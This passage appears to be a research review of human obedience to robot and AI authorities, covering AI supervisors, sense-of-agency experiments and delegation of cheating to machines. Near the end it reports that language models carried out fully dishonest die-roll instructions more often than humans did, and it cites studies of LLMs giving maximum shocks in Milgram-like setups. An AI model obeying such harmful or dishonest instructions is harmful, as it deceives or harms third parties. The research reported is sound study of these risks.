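Obedience may also depend on whether the task is boring or embarrassing. To quit a boring task, a participant has to tell the instructor she won't help any more, which is awkward with a person but much less so with a machine. Haring and colleagues suggest that reminding people that a robot has no feelings to hurt might reduce undesirable compliance. A human instructor makes an embarrassing task awkward to refuse, but may also make it more embarrassing to do. These two effects could cancel out, so that participants obey a person and a machine about equally.

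Schneeberger's questionnaire results don't support the explanation that people were more embarrassed in front of a human. If they were, they should have reported more shame with the actress, but the average on a five-point scale was 2.42 with her and 2.47 with the character.

When the task is harmful, participants may also obey because they don't believe the harm is real. They may doubt that a university would let a robot electrocute someone, and so guess that the learner is safe. In Milgram's archive, people who doubted the shocks tended to go further. If the robot's orders made more people suspicious than the professor's did, some of them obeyed the robot because they thought the learner was safe, and the 90% obedience rate overstates the robot's authority.

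The best way to separate the effects of harm and tedium would be to give both kinds of task to similar people, with the same robot and equally long sessions. The Polish researchers have come closest, since several of them worked on both the shock study and the repetitive-work study. Their gaps of 0 and 12 points are too similar to show that the kind of task matters.

Task length seems the best explanation for the gap in file renaming. Small samples and a ceiling effect seem to explain why the shock study found no difference. Task length fits Haring's studies less well, because people there stopped obeying the robots within minutes. They may have seen no reason to believe a robot that told them they needed more practice.

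People can work differently under a robot than under a human even when the obedience rates are close. Maj's participants worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot, which he attributes to lower motivation. Haring's cadets also took longer over each image with the Nao than with the human coach (18.5 seconds against 14.1), but they were no less accurate.

### The university behind the machine

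A university or military academy backed every robot experimenter in these studies. People had recruited the participants, obtained their consent and put the robot in charge. A participant who obeyed the robot may therefore have been obeying the institution rather than the robot. This is the main confound in the research, so an obedience rate of 46% doesn't show how many people would obey a robot that nobody had authorised.

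The Manitoba study illustrates the confound. The researchers told participants that they were helping the engineering department test a new robot with advanced artificial intelligence. Participants who believed this had a reason to keep going even when the robot's demands made no sense, since leaving might spoil the engineers' test. The paper raises the possibility that participants attributed the robot's authority to a person.

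Haring's team had the experimenter tell participants that the coach was there to help them learn. They deliberately included this confound and called it delegated authority. The design is realistic, because a robot supervisor in a workplace would also have an employer behind it. But the experiment therefore measures how well a human's authority transfers to a robot, and provides little evidence about whether the robot has any authority of its own.

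Such a confound could explain why the robot's body made so little difference. If people were obeying the researchers rather than the robot, it wouldn't matter much whether the instructions came from a small humanoid, a disc or a computer server. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on the authority people attribute to the robot than on its body or apparent autonomy.

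The university's backing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the human experimenters had it too, and people obeyed them much more in the file-renaming and radar studies. A human experimenter may add some influence of his own, such as the awkwardness of refusing him. Alternatively, participants may have seen the man in the lab coat as a member of the university, with a right to speak for it, and the robot as university equipment. His position would then explain the gap without any special reluctance to obey machines.

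Saunderson and Nejat tested a robot with and without a human authority backing it, in a study described in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* Thirty-two people did memory tasks and puzzles with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter and called them in when they knocked, with no person in the room. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as his helper.

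Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter, the opposite of what Saunderson had expected. As a helper it had a success rate of about 60%. As the experimenter it persuaded about 45% of women and 25% of men, though with 16 people in each condition the difference between the sexes may well be due to chance. Saunderson suggests that participants didn't accept the robot as a legitimate authority, because they felt they had little in common with it and had no history with it that would lead them to trust it.

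The result also fits the idea that robots get authority from people, since Pepper did better with a human in charge. But Saunderson changed two things at once, the robot's role and the presence of a human experimenter, so people may simply have disliked being supervised by a robot. The robot also made suggestions about puzzles without insisting on them. People can reject a supervisor's hint and still follow the supervisor's orders, so the study is better evidence about advice than about obedience.

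Researchers could separate the robot's authority from the university's by having the experimenter and the robot give conflicting instructions. Before leaving, the experimenter would tell participants that the team already has enough data and that they should stop as soon as they get bored. The robot would then insist that they continue. Anyone who tried to leave and then obeyed the robot would be going against the experimenter's instructions. A second group would get the same robot and prods, but the experimenter would ask for as much data as possible. If obedience was high only in the second group, the robot's authority came mostly from the researchers.

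The experiment would also need a group with no instruction-giver, as Haring and colleagues recommend for future work, because nobody knows how many of the 46% would have stayed anyway.

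## Do people follow rules and unethical instructions that come from an AI?

Unlike robots, which give orders in person or over a video link, an AI system can instruct people with only a line of text. Researchers have compared how people respond to such instructions and to matching ones from a human. People followed a harmless rule equally often whether it came from ChatGPT or from a stranger. But they complied less with an AI supervisor than with a human one when told to treat someone unfairly or to do a good deed.

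### A rule that costs money

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested the harmless rule on 977 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person saw 20 coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed "Stop", and each remaining coin was worth $0.10. The rule was to press "Stop" only after a sign on the screen had changed from minus to plus, which happened after 12 seconds.

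By then, 12 coins had gone. Someone who followed the rule could earn at most 8 × $0.10 = $0.80, compared with 20 × $0.10 = $2.00 for someone who pressed at once. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Breaking it also saved no time, because participants had to wait out the remaining seconds anyway.

The real stakes were lower than these figures suggest, because the researchers paid a bonus for only one of the study's four parts, picked at random. If each part was equally likely to be picked, following the rule cost about $0.30 on average, compared with a fixed fee of $2.29.

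In the instructions, 487 participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other 490 read that a Prolific user had. Both statements were true only in a limited sense, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves and then asked 291 people and a version of ChatGPT whether they would impose it. About 28% of the people said yes, as did ChatGPT in 45 of 100 separate chats.

People followed ChatGPT's rule about as often as the human's (64.3% and 63.9%, which works out to 313 people following the rule in each group). The researchers had expected people to follow the human's rule more often.

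The researchers also tested whether the true gap was small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 6.7 percentage points, based on an earlier estimate of how far people change their behaviour in this task to please an experimenter. The test indicated that the gap was within this limit. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, which is much narrower than in the study of shocks on a robot's orders.

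This is strong evidence that people in this task treated the two rules alike, but weaker evidence about AI as an authority than the paper's title suggests. The human who set the rule was an anonymous stranger with no more right to make rules than the participant. In earlier work by the same group, people also complied about equally whether the rule came from the experimenter, a stranger, a political ally or a political opponent. People may therefore be responding to the rule itself, with little regard for its source. The researchers' own authority may also have affected compliance, as with the robots.

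### Expectations and closeness

Suri and colleagues explain the high compliance with the CRISP framework, in which compliance (C) depends on respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and preferences about what happens to other people (P). In the coins task, the incentives favour breaking the rule and nobody else gains or loses, which leaves respect for rules and social expectations as reasons to comply.

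To measure the effect of expectations, the researchers asked participants whether they would follow the rule if different proportions of people disapproved of breaking it. With ChatGPT's rule, 43.9% said they would comply if at most a fifth of people disapproved, and 73.9% if more than four-fifths did. With the human's rule, the figures were 44.3% and 79.6%. The difference between 73.9% and 79.6% was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. How many others followed the rule also mattered, though somewhat less. About a third of participants said they would comply whatever others thought, which fits a plain respect for rules.

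Participants also rated how close they felt to ChatGPT and to another Prolific user by adjusting the overlap between two circles. On a scale from 1 to 11, they averaged 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for the Prolific user. Closeness to ChatGPT did not reliably predict who waited for the sign. Among those given ChatGPT's rule, 66.8% of the half who felt closer to it complied, compared with 61.7% of the other half, a difference that could be due to chance.

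Closeness did predict what people said they would do at different levels of disapproval. The half of participants who felt closer to ChatGPT were more willing to follow its rule at every level. Suri and colleagues conclude that people who feel closer to the rule-setter respond more strongly to what others think, but their figures suggest little difference. As disapproval rose from the lowest level to the highest, compliance with ChatGPT's rule rose by 31 points in the closer half and 29 in the more distant half. Participants rated their closeness after making all these choices, so having followed ChatGPT's rule may have made them feel closer to it.

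### An instruction to cut a single parent's pay

The coins rule cost only the person who followed it. In *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* (2023), Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four online experiments with 1,701 participants to test whether people follow instructions to harm someone else.

In the first, 491 people imagined working as a human-resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 and was the single parent of a two-year-old. After they named an amount, their supervisor told them that single parents were likely to miss more work, and that the cut should therefore be $4,151. The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior human-resources specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. In both cases, the supervisor would also decide the participant's promotions and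 pay rises.

The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the supervisor's figure:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (supervisor's figure − first choice)

Participants scored 0 if they ignored the instruction and 1 if they adopted the supervisor's figure. The average score was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. If a participant first proposed a cut of $1,000, the supervisor's figure was $3,151 higher. At the average scores, that participant would end at about $1,977 with the human supervisor and $1,756 with the AI.

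In this example, the AI supervisor still increases Jamie's pay cut by $756. That is over three times the difference between the two supervisors, so the AI's instruction affected people considerably. Some of this effect may not be obedience, because a large number can raise people's estimates whoever mentions it. No group saw $4,151 without an instruction from a supervisor, so the experiment can't show how much the instruction itself added.

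The fourth experiment involved what 320 participants took to be a real person's money. Each participant recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner, based on how well they expected the partner to do in a short concentration task. The partner's profile, which the researchers had invented, described an unemployed single parent with a small child. The supervisor then wrote that such parents are often tired or distracted and suggested 8 cents. Adherence was 0.40 with the human and 0.29 with the AI, a gap of 0.29 standard deviations. (The researchers paid everyone the same bonus in the end.)

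This makes it harder to dismiss the gap as a product of imagined scenarios. But participants were promised extra money for predicting their partner's performance accurately. Someone who lowered the bonus may have thought the supervisor's forecast was right, which is closer to taking advice than to obeying an unethical order.

### Does the AI's lack of a mind explain the gap?

Lanz and colleagues suggest that people follow an AI's instructions less because they see less of a mind in it, by which they mean the ability to think, plan and feel. In the first experiment, people rated the AI lower on these abilities, and those who saw more of a mind in their supervisor followed instructions more. The researchers then directly varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have.

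In the second experiment, one AI was described as having a human name, a human-sounding voice, high computing power and the ability to experience emotions. The other, CompNet, had a robotic voice, little computing power and no emotions. Participants saw more of a mind in the first AI, but adherence was 0.27 with both, compared with 0.37 with a human supervisor.

In the third experiment, the researchers varied the human manager instead. Adherence was 0.42 with a manager who was good at planning and showed empathy, and 0.26 with one who struggled with both. Adherence with the AI was 0.27, about the same as with the second manager, although participants still saw more of a mind in him than in the AI.

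Lowering a human's apparent mind reduced adherence, but raising an AI's did not increase it. Lanz and colleagues suggest that people hold an AI with more of a mind more responsible for an immoral instruction, which could cancel out any increase in adherence. This is possible, but they proposed it to explain a result they hadn't expected. In the third experiment, people may have discounted the instructions of a manager who couldn't think things through simply because they doubted his competence.

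Participants could also assume that a human supervisor knew something about Jamie from working with her or him, but they had no reason to assume this of a program. Lanz and colleagues accept that this assumption could have made the human's instruction seem more justified.

They also looked for the kinds of people who treat the two supervisors most differently. They used a causal forest, which builds thousands of decision trees that each sort participants into groups by traits such as age. Within each group, the method compares people who had the AI supervisor with people who had the human one, then averages the results over all the trees. They estimated that about 90% of participants would adhere less to the AI than to the human.

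The gap between obeying the human and obeying the AI was larger among people with a stronger general tendency to obey leaders without dissent, the trait that mattered most. It was also larger among older people, those with more work experience and, surprisingly, those more optimistic about AI. This was an exploratory analysis of a single experiment, but it fits the finding that Air Force cadets' training in following orders didn't seem to carry over to robots. People who readily obey a boss may be responding to a relationship they don't have with a machine.

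### Good advice from an AI

In *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025) found that people complied less with an AI than with a human even when it recommended something kind. An objection to a machine telling them to harm someone may therefore not fully explain why people resist an AI's unethical instructions.

The 1,642 participants include those in pilot studies; the six main experiments had 1,473. In the 2024 version of the paper, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, participants imagined being an employee and said how much they would donate, volunteer or walk for charity. A human or AI supervisor then recommended an amount, and participants gave a final answer. The researchers used the same measure of adherence as Lanz and colleagues.

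| What the supervisor recommended | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 98,000 steps in a week for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 5,600 yuan for a team member in difficulty | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 5,600 yuan for disaster relief, which the supervisor will evaluate | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5,600 yuan for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
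| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.62 (humanlike AI), 0.42 (plain AI) |

The direction is consistent, but the individual averages are unreliable. The measure divides by the distance between the participant's first choice and the supervisor's figure, so it can produce extreme scores when the two are close. Someone who first offers 400 hours and then 500 scores 100 ÷ 16 = 6.25, though the supervisor asked for only 16 hours more. A few such scores can shift an average substantially. In the first experiment, the gap was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' age, gender and familiarity with AI.

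Participants could also make these promises without having to keep them. Volunteering 416 hours a year means eight hours every weekend, and few people who agree to that in a questionnaire would do it. The supervisors recommended these good deeds but didn't demand them, and the one who suggested the 98,000 steps added that participants were free to choose.

Even so, these results affect how the pay-cut experiments should be interpreted. Lanz and colleagues mention that replacing human supervisors with AI could make employees less likely to obey unethical orders, though they hesitate to recommend it. If people discount an AI's moral instructions whatever their content, employees would also be less likely to follow its ethical ones.

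### Fear of being judged

Xu and colleagues think people comply less with an AI because they worry less about what it thinks of them, a worry psychologists call evaluation apprehension. In the experiment with the team member, participants worried more about a human supervisor's opinion than an AI's, and those who worried more complied more. But by the researchers' estimates, this difference in worry explained only about a ninth of the gap in compliance (0.04 of 0.35). In the experiment with the sick child, they report that it explained the whole gap.

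The disaster-relief experiment is better evidence, because the researchers varied the worry directly. Half of the 272 participants read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation. The other half read that the supervisor would evaluate only their work. Adherence averaged 0.61 in the first group and 0.26 in the second. People adhered more to the human than to the AI when the donation would be evaluated, but there was no significant difference when it would not.

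This is stronger evidence for fear of judgement than the pay-cut experiments are for perceived mind. The two explanations are related, since an entity without a mind can't think badly of anyone. Xu and colleagues found that perceived mind as a whole did not explain the gap, though the AI's perceived ability to communicate explained a small part of it.

The evidence conflicts on whether people give more weight to an AI's judgement when it seems more human. At the children's home, an AI that introduced itself by name in the first person got more compliance than one described in the third person. In Lanz's second experiment, a human name and voice made no difference to adherence. In research from Georgia Tech, users liked a personable AI more but were more likely to obey one that sounded robotic. These studies used different tasks, so a humanlike manner may increase compliance when an AI recommends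 charity but not when it gives other kinds of instruction.

Xu and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their further claim that the gap disappears among people who tend to see human qualities in animals and objects. The estimated gap was 0.30 for people with a weak tendency and 0.19 for people with a strong one. Only the first was statistically significant, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that the gap differs between the groups.

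### Why people treated the coins rule differently

Chance probably doesn't explain why the results of the coins study and the supervisor studies differ. Most of the supervisor studies found gaps of around 0.3 standard deviations, which by a standard conversion would be about 13 percentage points in the coins task. The coins study rules out a gap much over 6 points.

Part of the reason may be that the coins rule had no moral content, so people could follow it without asking whether ChatGPT understood right and wrong. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, which compared AI and human managers' moral judgements, also suggests that acceptance of AI depends on the kind of decision, especially when moral norms are ambiguous. But harm can't be the crucial difference, since people also discounted the AI's advice to give to charity.

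Another difference is that the coins were real money, while most of the supervisor experiments asked people to imagine a workplace. People may overestimate how readily they would disobey a machine. But in Lanz's fourth experiment, participants thought they were deciding a real person's bonus, and the gap was about the same as in the imagined workplaces.

Monitoring explains more of the pattern. In the coins task, nobody would confront or reward participants for what they did, and they would never deal with the rule-setter again. In most of the supervisor studies, participants imagined a boss who assessed them every day. Even in the experiment with the real bonus, the supervisor saw the first recommendation and replied to it. A human supervisor's opinion of participants can give him an advantage over an AI only if he is going to form one. When Xu and colleagues removed the evaluation, the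 human's advantage became too small to detect.

The human's rank may matter just as much. Alex Davie was an experienced specialist with power over the participant's career, whereas the Prolific user was a stranger with no special standing. An AI may have about as much influence as a stranger but less than a boss, in which case both results would be correct.

These differences occur together, so the existing studies can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could separate the effects of monitoring and rank with the coins task by making the rule-setter either a stranger or a manager, human or AI, and telling half of each group that the rule-setter will see when they pressed "Stop". Compliance with the human and the AI should differ only among participants told this if monitoring explains the gap, and only when the rule-setter is a manager if rank explains it.

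### When an AI insists

In all of these studies, the AI gave a rule or instruction and left the decision to the participant. It never answered a refusal or told anyone to continue. The pay-cut experiments come closest to testing a binding demand, because participants said what they wanted before the supervisor intervened. But those who then moved towards the supervisor's figure may have changed their minds, and in the imagined workplace, defying the supervisor could damage their careers.

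Searches found no studies from 2025 or 2026 in which a conversational AI presses people to continue with a harmful task. Recent Milgram-style work has mostly put language models in the participant's place, as in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's (2026) *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* and the Israeli research described in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. Other researchers study people who give dishonest tasks to an AI, as described in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

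The closest recent study with human participants is *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used a Wizard of Oz set-up with recorded answers. Participants heard what they took to be an autonomous AI answer moral questions in a robotic voice, sometimes with a short philosophical justification, before giving their own answers aloud. The supposed AI did the same task as the participants and had no authority over them, so the experiment tests whether people conform to a machine's opinion, not whether they would obey its orders.

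## What happens to the sense of responsibility when orders are taken or given?

Break-off points and adherence scores measure what people do when instructed, but not whether they feel that they are the ones doing it. Milgram's explanation of obedience, the agentic state, depends on this feeling, and his only evidence about it was his participants' own accounts.

Emilie Caspar and her colleagues therefore looked for a measure that is harder to distort. They study the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's action and its result. This is narrower than feeling responsible. A manager can feel responsible for an employee's mistake without feeling that she made it herself.

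### Shocks for small payments

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested pairs of volunteers who took turns as agent and victim. In one group, the agent could press a key that gave the victim a real, mildly painful shock and earned the agent a little money, or another key that did neither. In a larger group, the harmful key took money from the victim instead. Agents made 60 of these choices freely, while the experimenter looked away. In other rounds, the experimenter stood next to them and told them which key to press.

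Everyone had felt the shocks themselves, so the experiment avoids the doubts about deception raised by Milgram's results. But agents who were free to choose gave a shock in about 31 of 60 rounds, so many of the orders told people to do something they would have done anyway for the money. The researchers call the ordered rounds "coercion", but nobody used threats and no participant withdrew. The experiment is good evidence of what it is like to follow an order, but much weaker evidence about whether people treat demands as binding.

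Each key press produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and the agent estimated the gap in milliseconds. People usually perceive this gap as shorter when they move voluntarily than when something else moves them, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. Psychologists call this intentional binding. Caspar's team assumes that the gap seems shorter the more a person feels like the author of the action, and therefore interprets a longer estimate as a weaker sense of agency.

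The estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. The increase was about the same whether the harm was financial or physical. An order to leave the victim alone also had much the same effect as an order to shock her, so the increase seems to come from being told what to do, whether or not the order is to do harm.

In a second experiment, which gave similar time estimates, participants also rated their responsibility. They averaged 87% when they chose freely and 35% under orders. Caspar and colleagues conclude that people experience an ordered action as closer to a passive movement, because time estimates under orders didn't differ significantly from those for passive movements. The rest of their data fit this conclusion less well. Participants felt only 18% responsible for passive movements, about half as much as for ordered ones. The brain's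 early electrical response to the tone was weaker under orders than in free choice, but it was also weaker than after passive movements, so something besides a loss of control may have reduced it. Participants may have paid less attention to the tone because an experimenter was standing over them.

### Do the time estimates measure agency?

The main advantage of interval estimation is that participants don't know which answer would make them look better. However, *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* describes the relationship between these estimates and the sense of agency as still debated, and mentions recent work proposing that the estimates reflect the experience of agency only indirectly.

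One rival explanation is that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not they caused the effect themselves. This can't easily explain Caspar's result, because the key caused the tone in both conditions. Attention is a more serious problem, because a participant under orders has to listen, remember the instruction and match it to a key, and this extra work might change how long a short gap seems.

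The original experiment also always put the free rounds first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later estimates. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) corrected this by varying the order. Their version ran online, the harm was financial, and the victim was not a real participant. The experimenter left before it started, and participants heard recorded instructions. Estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when participants followed orders and 348 when they chose freely, whichever came first.

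This gap is only about a third the size of the one Caspar's team found. The online setting may have made the estimates less precise, and Akyüz and colleagues didn't check whether participants believed the victim was real. Still, the result shows that a recording can produce the effect with nobody else in the room. The evidence that orders change people's time estimates is therefore fairly good, but the estimates are safer to interpret alongside what participants say about their responsibility.

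### Does responsibility pass to the commander?

If the person who carries out an order feels less like the author of the act, the person who gives the order might feel more like its author. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this in *Only giving orders?* with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In some rounds the agent decided whether to give a shock while the commander watched. In others the commander decided and told the agent what to do, and both earned €0.05 for each shock.

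| Role | Average estimate when the agent chose | Average estimate when the commander chose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 437 milliseconds | 487 milliseconds |
| Commander | 475 milliseconds | 477 milliseconds |

The agents' estimates rose when they followed orders, as before. The commanders' estimates hardly changed, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about four times more likely if giving the order made no difference than if it did. Caspar and colleagues conclude that when one person commands another, neither feels agency for the result.

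The participants' ratings don't support such a bleak conclusion. They rated their responsibility at 41% as agents under orders, but at 81.5% as commanders, which was not significantly below the 89% they gave as free agents. The time estimates may not reflect the commanders' sense of responsibility because commanders judged the gap between the agent's key press and the tone. Their own action was giving the order, which came earlier, and nobody measured how close the order seemed to the result.

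The agents' results are more relevant to legitimacy because their commander was another volunteer with no scientific position, who would play the victim when they swapped roles. Her orders still lengthened agents' estimates by 50 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the experimenter's orders in 2016. Rank may have very little effect on how obeying feels, even if it strongly affects whether people obey, though this commander had the experimenter's backing.

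### Civilians, cadets and officers

In one of two studies, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 civilian students with 38 junior officer cadets. Either a ranked officer or a civilian gave the orders, and the time estimates did not differ between the two.

Military experience did make a difference. Civilians perceived longer gaps when following orders than when choosing freely, but junior cadets did not. In the other study, 30 senior cadets showed the same increase as civilians, while 28 junior cadets and 27 privates again showed none. The researchers suggest that life in a strict hierarchy weakens people's sense of agency even when they are free to choose, and that officer training restores it.

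The estimates can't fully support this explanation, because of how the researchers standardised them. They converted each estimate to a score that compares it with the same person's other estimates:

score = (estimate − that person's average) ÷ that person's standard deviation

The conversion removes differences in the overall level of people's estimates. Suppose one cadet's estimates average 300 milliseconds in both conditions and another's average 500. Both cadets score about zero throughout, although by the method's logic the first has a much stronger sense of agency. A junior cadet's score near zero in free choice therefore shows only that orders changed his estimates very little, not whether he felt a little agency or a lot across the two conditions.

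The brain's response to the tone is better evidence of a difference in level, because the researchers didn't standardise it in this way. The response was stronger in senior cadets than in privates, both when they chose freely and when they followed orders. But it didn't differ between junior cadets and civilians, though it should have if a few years of hierarchy had weakened the cadets' responses. Cadets who later left the academy seem to have had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which counts against the idea that senior cadets are simply the ones who started with more of it. Following the same people through their training would be a much better test than comparing groups at one moment.

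A brain-imaging study by Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025), *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, compared 24 civilians with 19 officer cadets, each of whom acted as both agent and commander. Following orders reduced the sense of agency in both roles. The researchers linked the sense of agency to activity in brain areas that included some at the front and back, and found no difference in this activity between civilians and cadets.

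With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The cadets' drop in agency is closer to that of the senior cadets in 2020 than to that of the junior ones. Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* that officers learn to take responsibility for their actions, and that people who only carry out orders might respond differently. The study therefore doesn't establish whether privates respond the same way.

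### Giving orders to a robot

People's sense of agency falls when a computer or an experimenter chooses their action, according to earlier work cited in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's own experiments, the machine receives orders instead of giving them.

Participants lay in a brain scanner or sat wearing electrodes on their heads, and watched the victim's hand on live video. In some rounds they decided whether to order a shock, and either a human agent or a robot pressed the button. The robot was a simple mechanical device with nothing humanlike about it. In other rounds, participants were intermediaries who passed the experimenter's orders on to the human agent. These orders were recordings, though participants thought the experimenter was speaking live.

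The study with electrodes had 48 participants:

| Participant's position | Felt responsibility | Shocks ordered in 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding a robot | 86% | 22.6 |
| Commanding a person | 76% | 22.5 |
| Passing on orders to a person | 56% | 27.5 (the experimenter ordered 30) |

The time estimates were about the same in all three positions. It isn't clear whether participants felt equally strong or equally weak agency, because nobody in this study pressed the shock button themselves. The 2018 results suggest it was weak. This study conflicts with the 2025 study, in which following orders did reduce commanders' sense of agency.

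About a third of a second after a shock, the commander's brain showed a larger electrical response to the victim's pain when a robot had pressed the button than when a person had. Caspar and colleagues offer the same explanation for this and for the higher responsibility ratings. A commander can tell herself that she shares the blame with a human agent, who has a mind and could in principle refuse, but not with a device that only does what she says.

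This complicates the common claim that a machine between a person and a victim always creates moral distance, making the harm feel less like one's own. Here the machine seems to have reduced that distance. However, the effect is fragile. In the scanner study, participants felt about equally responsible with the robot (82%) and the person (81%), and their brain responses didn't differ, although only a large difference would have been detectable with 23 usable scans. The electrode study also lost many participants, including some who were excluded because they ordered shocks almost never or almost always, so their brain responses couldn't be compared reliably.

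Despite the stronger brain response with the robot, participants ordered practically the same number of shocks from it as from the person. Those whose brains responded more strongly to the victim's pain from about 0.4 to 0.9 seconds after the shock ordered fewer shocks, but the signal that was stronger with the robot came earlier and had no clear relationship to how many shocks people ordered.

Machines that give advice may have a different effect from machines that take orders. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), input from an AI system swayed participants' decisions in difficult moral choices. Their time estimates suggested more agency in these situations, but they said they felt less responsible, which is another reason not to treat time estimates as a measure of how responsible someone feels.

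### Letting a machine do the cheating

The best evidence that machines create moral distance comes from studies of dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with over 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

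Participants instructed the machine in one of three ways. With explicit rules, they stated what it should report for each roll, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to specify the false reports. With supervised learning, they chose a set of example reports, honest or dishonest, for the machine to imitate. With goal setting, they only had to indicate how far it should favour profit over accuracy.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated to a machine, about 75% were honest if they gave it explicit rules, but only about 12% to 16% were if they set it a goal. Supervised learning fell between the two. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the effects of the vaguer methods held whether participants chose to delegate or had to, so dishonest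 people choosing the machine can't explain the pattern.

People lied more when their instructions could be less explicit about the lie. This suggests that vague instructions create much of the distance people feel from what they did, since the machine was equally inhuman in every case. Someone who asks for profit can tell himself that he never asked for a false report. But the goal setting may also have made cheating seem acceptable, because the researchers offered profit as an alternative to accuracy. Some participants may have felt they were using an option they had been given, and so needed no distance from what they did.

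In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a large language model. They didn't consistently ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Köbis and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions written for the particular task could reduce the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

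These results can be reconciled with the robot experiment. In both, when people had to state what they wanted, they requested about as much from a machine as from a person. Commanders in Caspar's experiment gave the robot one specific order at a time and saw the victim's hand twitch right afterwards, so they had little room for self-deception. People who gave a die-rolling machine a profit goal had much more room, and they saw nobody suffer. To separate the effect of giving specific orders from that of seeing the victim, researchers could let participants give the robot either specific orders or a general goal, such as earning as much as possible, while the victim's hand stays in view.

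The robot experiment also couldn't show what is lost when a machine replaces a human subordinate, because the human agent was a member of the research team who always obeyed. Real subordinates sometimes refuse, as did 10 of the 48 participants when they had to pass on the experimenter's orders, each withholding some of the shocks. A commander who feels more responsible with a robot may still do more harm with it, because there is no person in between who might refuse.

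### Who will refuse?

Caspar's experiments up to 2018 can't show whether people obey because orders weaken their sense of agency. They compared how people felt when obeying and when choosing freely, but didn't compare people who obeyed with people who refused. Participants in such experiments almost never disobey.

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, got more refusals by telling participants explicitly that they didn't have to follow the instructions. They compared 53 officer cadets with 56 civilians from an earlier study. Participants did two runs of the task in one brain-scanning session. In each run, a recorded voice told them to give a shock in 80 rounds and not to give one in another 40. Every cadet refused at least one order to give a shock. In the run that measured agency, 62% of cadets refused in at least a tenth of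 all rounds, compared with 75% of civilians.

Participants, especially cadets, gave longer time estimates when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, which suggests they felt less agency. If refusing meant taking back control, one would expect the opposite. Yet cadets with a stronger sense of agency overall refused more often, with a correlation of −0.43 between their standardised time estimates and their refusals. Both findings could be true, because people who feel in control of their actions may be more willing to refuse even if refusing takes effort and feels less natural than obeying. Disobeying also takes extra attention, which could lengthen the estimates regardless of how much agency the person feels.

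Neither finding is very secure. The Bayesian analyses of the difference between obeying and disobeying were inconclusive, and the correlation weakened to −0.29 when the researchers used the errors in participants' estimates instead of standardised scores. Refusal was more closely related to cadets' reported feelings. Those who felt worse about giving shocks and sorrier for the victim refused more, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.65, compared with about 0.3 for feeling responsible. But cadets gave these ratings afterwards, and those who had refused many times might have chosen ratings that helped explain why.

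A weaker sense of agency under orders is therefore a poor predictor of who will obey. It appears on average in groups where nearly everyone complies, and it is just as strong when the order is harmless. To show that it causes obedience, researchers would have to strengthen some people's sense of agency beforehand and see whether they refuse more often. Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee restraint. In the 2018 study, participants felt highly responsible as commanders but still ordered shocks in an average of 31.6 of 60 rounds, compared with 29.2 when they were free agents and pressed the key themselves.

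## What happens when a language model is put in the participant's place?

Köbis and colleagues found that language models cheat on instruction more readily than people do. Other researchers have given a model the part of Milgram's participant, with scripted text as the experimenter and the learner. Some want a substitute for human participants, because a model can go through thousands of sessions cheaply and without putting anyone under stress. Others want to know how AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, respond when someone in charge insists on something harmful. A good substitute would obey about as often as people do, whereas a safe agent would refuse even where most people would give in.

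### Simulating a sample of people

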